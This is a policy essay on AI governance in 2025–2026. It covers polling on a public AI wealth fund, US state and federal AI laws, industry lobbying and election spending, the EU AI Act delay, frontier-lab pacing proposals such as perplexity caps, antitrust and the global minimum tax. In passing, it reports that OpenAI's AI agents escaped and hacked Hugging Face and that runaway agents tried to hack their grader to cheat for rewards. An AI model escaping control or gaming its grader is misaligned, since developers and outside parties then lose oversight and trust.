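A survey published in July 2026 found that 69% of Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public wealth fund. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 and paid for the survey itself. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Schena (2026) paraphrases the question as whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, the more common name for a public wealth fund.

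In that form, the question included no costs, such as losses for people whose pension funds own AI shares. Sanders introduced his bill on the first day of the survey, so most respondents had probably heard few arguments against it. When the question included his name, support fell only to 64%, according to HRD's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports an earlier survey that June, in which people chose from a list of AI policies they would ask politicians to adopt. A tax that would pay a dividend came first, but only 39.9% chose it. Most Americans seem to accept public ownership when a pollster suggests it, but fewer seem likely to demand it themselves.

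Congress has not acted on that support. Fortune reported in June that the bill had no cosponsors, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Trump's interest has not helped, because he and Sanders want different things. A Republican can support a small voluntary stake, tell voters that they will get a share of AI, and still oppose the bill.

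Olson's theory explains part of the failure. The companies and their owners would lose $7 trillion, so they have a strong reason to organise, and they already spend heavily on lobbying. The theory's usual point about voters' ignorance fits less well, since most people would notice $1,000 a year. But voters can still free-ride on other people's campaigning.

In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has argued for a national wealth fund that would help give every citizen some capital. A British fund would have to buy most of its AI shares, because few of the leading companies are British. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. Most countries are in a weaker position than Britain, with no large AI companies to tax and little money to invest.

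A national fund also pays only that nation's residents. Sanders's bill bases the public's claim on the idea that AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", and that the wealth it creates must benefit humanity. But the payments would go only to people in the United States, although writers and programmers around the world wrote the books and code that companies used to train their models. Divided among everyone on Earth, the same $350 billion would come to about $43 each.

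## Company influence on AI law in the United States and the European Union

While Sanders's bill for a public stake did not advance, members of Congress tried several times to pass a federal law that would override the states' AI laws, which many AI companies wanted. Most of the laws in this dispute are about safety and fairness, not about sharing AI's benefits. But the same governments would have to pass any tax, public stake or duty to provide access, so the extent of companies' influence over them matters. States, Congress and the European Union can all force AI developers to pay for the precautions in these laws.

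### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required developers to get outside audits and have a way to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

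A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's lighter replacement, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and caps fines at $1 million per violation. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute is the closest thing to benefit sharing in any of these laws, but the state would pay for it, not the companies, and only if legislators approve the funding.

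New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. After lobbying from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature agreed to amend it.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After Hochul's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those spending over $100 million on training | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
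| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | No dedicated office | New office in the state's financial regulator |

Companies had asked for rules that matched California's, and much of the new wording came from that state's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. The biggest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models, because most of what remains only requires companies to disclose what they are doing. The lower fines matter less, since even a $30 million fine is only 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $30 billion. Supporters of the bill gained an office to supervise the law and kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

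### The case against fifty sets of rules

Companies argue that fifty different state laws would delay useful products. Suppose a start-up that sells tutoring software has to spend $40,000 per state to check the local AI law and adapt its product. Selling in all fifty states would cost $2 million, which could bankrupt a company with $4 million in revenue but would be a negligible expense for one with $40 billion. The start-up might sell only in the largest states, and schools in Mississippi or Wyoming would have to wait.

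President Trump made this argument in the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which describes a patchwork of rules that is hardest on start-ups. Josh Vlasto, co-founder of the political group Leading the Future, said state laws would "slow us in the race against China", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. S&P Global (2025) reported a technology trade group's estimate that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion. But that estimate is for having no state rules, which is a different policy from replacing fifty sets of rules with one national rule.

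The argument is strongest for laws about how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which could have affected thousands of ordinary employers and lenders. It is much weaker for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on a few very rich developers and are now similar in both states. The argument also supports good national rules, which the first attempts to override state law did not include.

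### Attempts to override the states

In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried to add one to the annual defence bill. The White House's AI chief and a coalition of technology companies backed them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), but Republican leaders left the measure out. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) notes that this version, too, would have overridden most state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

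Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal state laws, so he used lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force only to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would leave child safety to the states.

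Legal pressure may have led Colorado to replace its AI discrimination law. Musk's company xAI sued over the law, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But legislators might have rewritten the law without the lawsuit, since they had already delayed it once and Polis had voiced doubts about it when he signed it.

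In Congress, a June 2026 draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock judged it the best federal framework yet for the most advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because the override was so broad (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

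The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, had a much narrower override. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The override would affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. In return, large developers would face annual audits and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

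Some of the pressure for these changes came from outside the industry. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI, credited them to "substantial engagement and feedback" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The override shrank again in November, when Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep any law that protects people more. As Broadband Breakfast points out, someone would then have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which they had wanted to avoid.

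By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any version. Democrats will control both chambers from January and seem more likely to pass a national minimum than a broad override (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

### What the election money bought

Companies and investors also tried to change who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. By the end of March 2026, its main committee had raised $75.5 million, according to filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people, a very small group in Olson's terms, had given $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president,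 Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

Unusually, supporters of stronger safeguards also had a wealthy backer. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit on their side that is linked to three super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that the group could not use this gift to influence federal elections, although a gift that covers other costs can free up money for campaigns. Anthropic's staff gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's statement in June that it had raised that amount in total. Public First Action does not have to name its donors.

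The writer Molly White tracks both networks' campaign spending from federal filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign spending | $37.6 million by early December | $23.3 million by late October |
| Races | 50 | 14 |
| Most expensive race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Including other groups, the pro-safety side spent $19 million on him, according to Fortune (2026). He lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future had helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

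All ten of the other candidates Public First Action backed in early primaries had already won, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. But a group can build such a record by backing likely winners, without changing any result.

Leading the Future spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost in November to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First had mixed results. A Colorado Republican it opposed lost his seat, but a Republican it had backed in an Alabama primary lost the general election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250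 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that the side this money backed had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called.

It is hard to say whether the money backfired, because Democrats did well across the country and many of the Republicans would probably have lost anyway. But voters were plainly unhappy with the industry. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and that even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

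The spending could still influence legislators it never targets. A state politician considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that an $8 million campaign might follow. The cryptocurrency industry spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law the industry wanted. White argues that such leverage depends on politicians fearing it, and that the 2026 results gave them less reason to.

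### Europe's AI Act and its delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies must test these systems for bias, keep records and make sure a person can step in.

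In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the main duties in the EU's AI Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed amendments to the Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version of these amendments in May 2026.

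| Rules | Original date | Date under the May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
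| Labels that computers can read in AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The companies got a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses, a 12-month delay for products, and no delay for general-purpose models. Until the high-risk rules apply, someone who loses a job offer because of a biased screening system has to rely on older laws. Parliament and the member states kept a requirement, which the Commission had wanted to remove, that companies register a system even if they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules.

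Technology companies lobby heavily in Brussels. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated in October 2025 that the industry was spending €151 million a year on it, up from €113 million two years earlier. But the delay also came about because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for how companies should comply. Some governments also wanted a pause because they feared Europe was falling behind, and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

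The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $900 million, compared with $3 million in New York.

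The office may struggle to use these powers. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research programmes or help European start-ups. The largest developers each have thousands of employees. No company appears to have been fined under the rules for general-purpose models so far, which is not surprising after four months because European investigations usually take years. The Commission's best-known AI case, about sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, began in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

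### Telling capture from persuasion

A law that changes after lobbying is not necessarily a case of capture, because companies know more about AI than most legislators do and are sometimes right that a bill is bad. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The experts worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler had expected industries to seek rules that keep rivals out. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, and they give an early view of how influence might work but do not measure how often it succeeded.

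Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl studied how the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They reported in 2025 that leading developers had special workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had much less access. The developers' access could lead to capture, but the drafters also needed to know how the models worked. The finished code was still strict enough that Meta refused to sign it.

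A better way to look for capture is to compare what companies asked for with what they got, and then consider other explanations. Private requests are especially useful. In 2023, *Time* magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The Senate's 99–1 vote is strong evidence against capture, at least in that case, because much of the industry wanted the override and lost. The European delay is less clear, since the companies got part of what they wanted, but the late standards alone could justify some of the delay.

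Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the bill's opponents had asked. He may have been persuaded by their arguments, but he also had reason to worry about losing investment, because California depends heavily on taxes from its technology industry. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power. A governor who fears that companies will leave may give way without being lobbied. Limits on lobbying or donations would do little to reduce this influence, but a national law would help because companies could not escape it by moving to another state.

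The RAISE Act shows how an early success for companies in one state can spread to another. Hochul could defend dropping the ban on dangerous models as a way to match California's law, which had no such ban because Newsom had vetoed the bill that contained one. Someone who looked only at New York might miss what companies had gained from that veto and see only a sensible effort to keep the rules consistent.

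This kind of comparison starts from a proposal, so it cannot detect whether companies kept an idea from being proposed at all. From 2024 to 2026, legislators debated audits, incident reports and fines much more than who should receive AI's profits. Apart from Sanders's bill, there were few proposals to make companies share those profits, so companies had little need to lobby against them.

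## Proposals by AI companies to slow down together

The AI laws of 2024 to 2026 mostly specify the precautions each company must take. They do less to reduce the competitive pressure to skip them. In 2026, several leading AI companies proposed easing that pressure by slowing down together, which could also reduce competition between them.

Companies racing to build AI can lose benefits they all want, because a company that cuts safety work keeps the time it saves while everyone shares the added risk. Suppose ten companies can each skip two months of testing. A company that skips takes $1 billion in sales from its rivals, but adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the ten companies $200 billion in total. The average cost of that risk is $2 billion, but the company that skips bears only a tenth of it, or $200 million, so it expects to end up $800 million ahead. If all ten skip, the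 extra sales cancel out and each company expects to lose $2 billion. The ten firms that would not pay for a joint training programme faced the same problem, but here a disaster would also hurt people outside the industry.

### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and Bova and colleagues later used it to study the Windfall Clause. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy if a rival wins safely as if it had won itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

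The chances of disaster below assume that capability ranges from 0 to 2 and that enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know when they choose their safety | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 20% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity. The average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so adding teams increases the danger. When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level equal to the capability range divided by the product of the number of teams and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, a capability range of 2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

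Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. For a team that doesn't know its position, the same cut would certainly reduce safety but only slightly improve its odds of winning. Openness between AI companies could therefore make a race more dangerous unless they also agree on limits.

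The percentages depend on invented numbers, and the model leaves out laws and agreements. It also assumes that more safety always means less speed, although customers may prefer a safer product. But fear of a disaster may not be enough to stop a race. In a newer model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a company expects its rivals to go ahead anyway, it would lose the prize by holding back and still be exposed to the disaster.

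### From an employees' letter to a proposed law

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its escaped AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By the day after publication, more than 1,200 people had signed the letter (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter but expected the need for pacing to come "at some point in the future" (statement quoted by Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

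In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for an immediate slowdown. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

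Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Two more proposals came out on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that companies would agree on the limits and need adequate safeguards before passing each one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law but rejected a general pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December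 4 to OpenAI's ideas about measurement.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Government help in building tools for a slowdown | Left open |
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators, then limits on the pace of progress | Evaluators working inside each company |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, testing and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Auditors, embedded evaluators and the government |
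| Altman and Brockman, November | Agreed limits on capability, with safeguards before each step | No outside body named |
| Kaplan, December | Several measures of capability used together | Evaluators working inside each company |

Amodei suggested that the legal wait last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman said came at "a real competitive cost". These steps show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about whether it would do so for a year while a rival gained on it.

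### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies base the limits on a comparison of their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Models read text in fragments called tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gives the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/16, and its square root is 1/4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

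OpenAI measures this on its own private code after pretraining, the first stage of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, which means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

Pretraining loss is now falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the AI evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that it fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since. A drop of 0.05 now takes about four months instead of more than two years. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure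 of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's reply, with scores from Anthropic's capability index.

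| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained this way can learn to cheat to get rewards, and OpenAI's runaway agents had tried to hack the system that graded them.

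Kaplan also points out that a company could change its loss by changing how it trains or tests a model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a company that trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, however capable it was.

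Subtler changes would be harder to catch. If a model's total loss on a passage is 20, its average loss per token is 0.8 when the company splits the passage into 25 tokens and 1.0 when it splits it into 20 longer ones. The company could use longer tokens to stay within a limit without making the model weaker. Even honest companies' figures can't be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code.

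A cap might only slow progress, even if every company complied honestly. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from using in full, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

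Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party oversees it. They think that a third party could easily write a shared test and that companies could add other limits later. Kaplan would also track how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those measures relate more directly to the danger, but they would probably make it harder to agree on whether a company has exceeded a limit.

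### Who may catch up

An agreement between AI companies to slow down can also preserve the leader's advantage, depending on how it limits progress. Suppose that on a shared test, where a lower loss is better, the leader has a loss of 0.70 and its closest rival 0.80. If no company may go below 0.70, the leader must stop and the rival catches up. If each company may instead reduce its loss by 0.05 a year, the rival stays 0.10 behind while the agreement lasts. A limit of 0.75 that exempts existing models would favor the leader even more, because only the leader could sell a model with a loss below 0.75.

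Amodei writes in his September essay that pacing could give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That sounds closer to the second arrangement than to the first. It may be the only kind a leading company would agree to, but the companies behind it would have to accept staying behind.

The kind of limit also matters to customers. AI becomes cheaper partly because followers match the leader's abilities and charge less. A limit on every company's speed would slow followers down, but a fixed ceiling on abilities would still let them catch up. Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

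Conditions for passing a limit can have the same effect. Pachocki would let companies continue once their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone. If the leading companies judge who has reached it, they can keep competitors waiting. They could address this concern by sharing their monitoring methods and leaving the judgement to someone who doesn't sell AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

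Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The strongest version of this charge assumes that Amodei is sincere and depends only on who gains from the rules. Karpf, who wants more regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race.

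Suppose audits, risk assessments and evaluators cost $50 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly 200 times that on computing in one quarter of 2026, but a start-up with $100 million would have to spend half its money on them. The leading companies also have most of the data and expertise needed to set the limits. Once those limits were law, the government would enforce them against newcomers at public expense, which is the kind of help Stigler thought industries want most. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, is one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

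Amodei's supporters can reply that a law could exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 does, so that it wouldn't burden start-ups until they became large. They can also point out that Anthropic has put some of its own proposals into practice, although its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants in law. Support from Altman and Musk makes it unlikely that the plan helps only Anthropic, but the established companies might still all gain at the expense of newcomers.

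Larsen and colleagues, who work for a group that forecasts AI progress, want stricter limits than OpenAI proposed. Their support suggests that the case for slowing down does not rest only on the companies' interests. If the danger is real, a rule may be worth having even if it protects incumbents, though there is still reason to remove that protection where possible. Sacks's charge is strongest against limits that the leading companies write and judge themselves, and much weaker against independent inspection that exempts small firms.

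### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without asking whether they did any good. For many other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A private deal between AI companies to delay better models would be legally risky under either approach.

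An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous.

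Competition law can also prohibit agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which held back a cleaner product, an AI agreement would aim to reduce harm. European law can exempt agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but companies would struggle to describe a slowdown that way.

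Companies have legally safer options, such as lobbying together for a rule, which American law generally protects. Once a limit is law, companies can obey it without an agreement with their rivals. Each could also adopt a limit on its own, as Pachocki suggested, but if the companies first discussed it in private, a court might infer an agreement from their matching behaviour. Admitting outside evaluators is less risky because it does not restrict what anyone sells. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

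Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's figures is meant to calm the race, but publishing them without an agreed limit could intensify it. He acknowledges that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, and in the racing model that knowledge makes teams cut safety.

### What a binding deal would need

A deal among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. If Chinese developers were six months behind, an American pause of more than six months could let them take the lead, so American companies would have a reason to refuse it. Amodei wants talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips. By November the two governments had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than limiting training.

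Developers of open-weight models would have to take part too. Once someone has downloaded a model, an agreement among developers can't stop them from improving it with reinforcement learning.

Inspectors would need more than a company's published loss. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train a model further to see whether the company has hidden some of the model's abilities. Embedded evaluators could do this if companies let them, but companies could later withdraw access they had granted voluntarily.

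The penalty would have to be very large to deter violations. If breaking a limit gains a company $5 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $10 billion. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single violation lasting 60 days would be only $60 million. Suspending a dangerous model, which the bill also allows, would hurt a company much more. A company that earned $30 billion a year from one model would lose $10 billion in sales during a four-month suspension. But the government could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show if the company had merely started training too early.

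## The global minimum tax and the right to tax AI profits

A government needs power over an AI company to suspend its model or tax its profits. Most countries have little such power, because the leading AI companies are mostly American and can often choose where to report their profits. Since 2021, about 140 governments have been trying to settle who may tax multinational companies and at what minimum rate. Their agreement covers large corporate groups in almost every industry and determines which governments could tax AI profits, including under Amodei's plan to share AI's gains mainly through taxes.

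### How countries compete away their own revenue

Suppose a software group earns $10 billion in profit from customers in a large country that taxes profits at 25%, so the group owes $2.5 billion. A small country offers a rate of 5%. Without moving any programmers, offices or customers, the group transfers its copyrights to a subsidiary there, which charges the rest of the group $10 billion a year to use them. The small country now collects $500 million, the large country loses $2.5 billion, and the shareholders keep the other $2 billion.

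The small country had few software profits of its own to tax, so the low rate costs it almost nothing. A neighbour can then offer 3%. Each government can gain revenue by undercutting the rest, but together they collect less than they would at a common rate. *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (2024), which models this contest mathematically, finds that countries compete hardest when companies can shift profits cheaply. Moving a factory is expensive, but moving a copyright requires mainly legal work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, estimated that companies booked $698 billion of profits a year in low-tax places, according to Bloomberg News' *Global Firms Face Radical Tax Changes If Minimum Levy Bites*.

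Tax law requires a subsidiary to charge the rest of its group what it would charge an unrelated buyer. An inspector can check the price of oil or shoes against similar sales, but developers almost never sell the full rights to a frontier model, so an inspector would have little to compare their price with.

### The two-part plan of 2021

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories joined a tax plan negotiated through the OECD. Its first part, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profits that companies earn from customers there, even if the companies have no local office. According to Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries’ Tax*, it would cover groups with at least €20 billion in annual revenue and reallocate a quarter of their profits above a 10% margin. A group with revenue of €100 billion and profits of €30 billion has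 €20 billion of profit above that margin, so its customers' countries could tax €5 billion.

Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% for groups with revenue above €750 million. If a group pays less than that rate in some country, other rules top up the tax to 15%. Pillar Two does not move taxable profits to the countries where customers are.

A group that books $10 billion of profit in a country taxing it at 5% pays $500 million there. At the 15% minimum rate it would pay $1.5 billion, so it owes a top-up of $1 billion before deductions. The main deduction protects profits from real activity by excluding an amount equal to 5% of the group's payroll and physical assets in the country from 2033, with higher percentages until then. At the 5% rate, a subsidiary that holds copyrights and has a payroll of $20 million saves only $100,000. If the group instead owned a $38 billion data centre there,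 the deduction would exclude $1.9 billion of profit and cut the top-up to $810 million. AI companies that own their data centres could therefore keep more low-taxed profit than most software companies.

### Who collects first

The country where the group books the profit may collect the $1 billion first. If it doesn't, the home country of the group's parent company may. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect the money and divide it among themselves.

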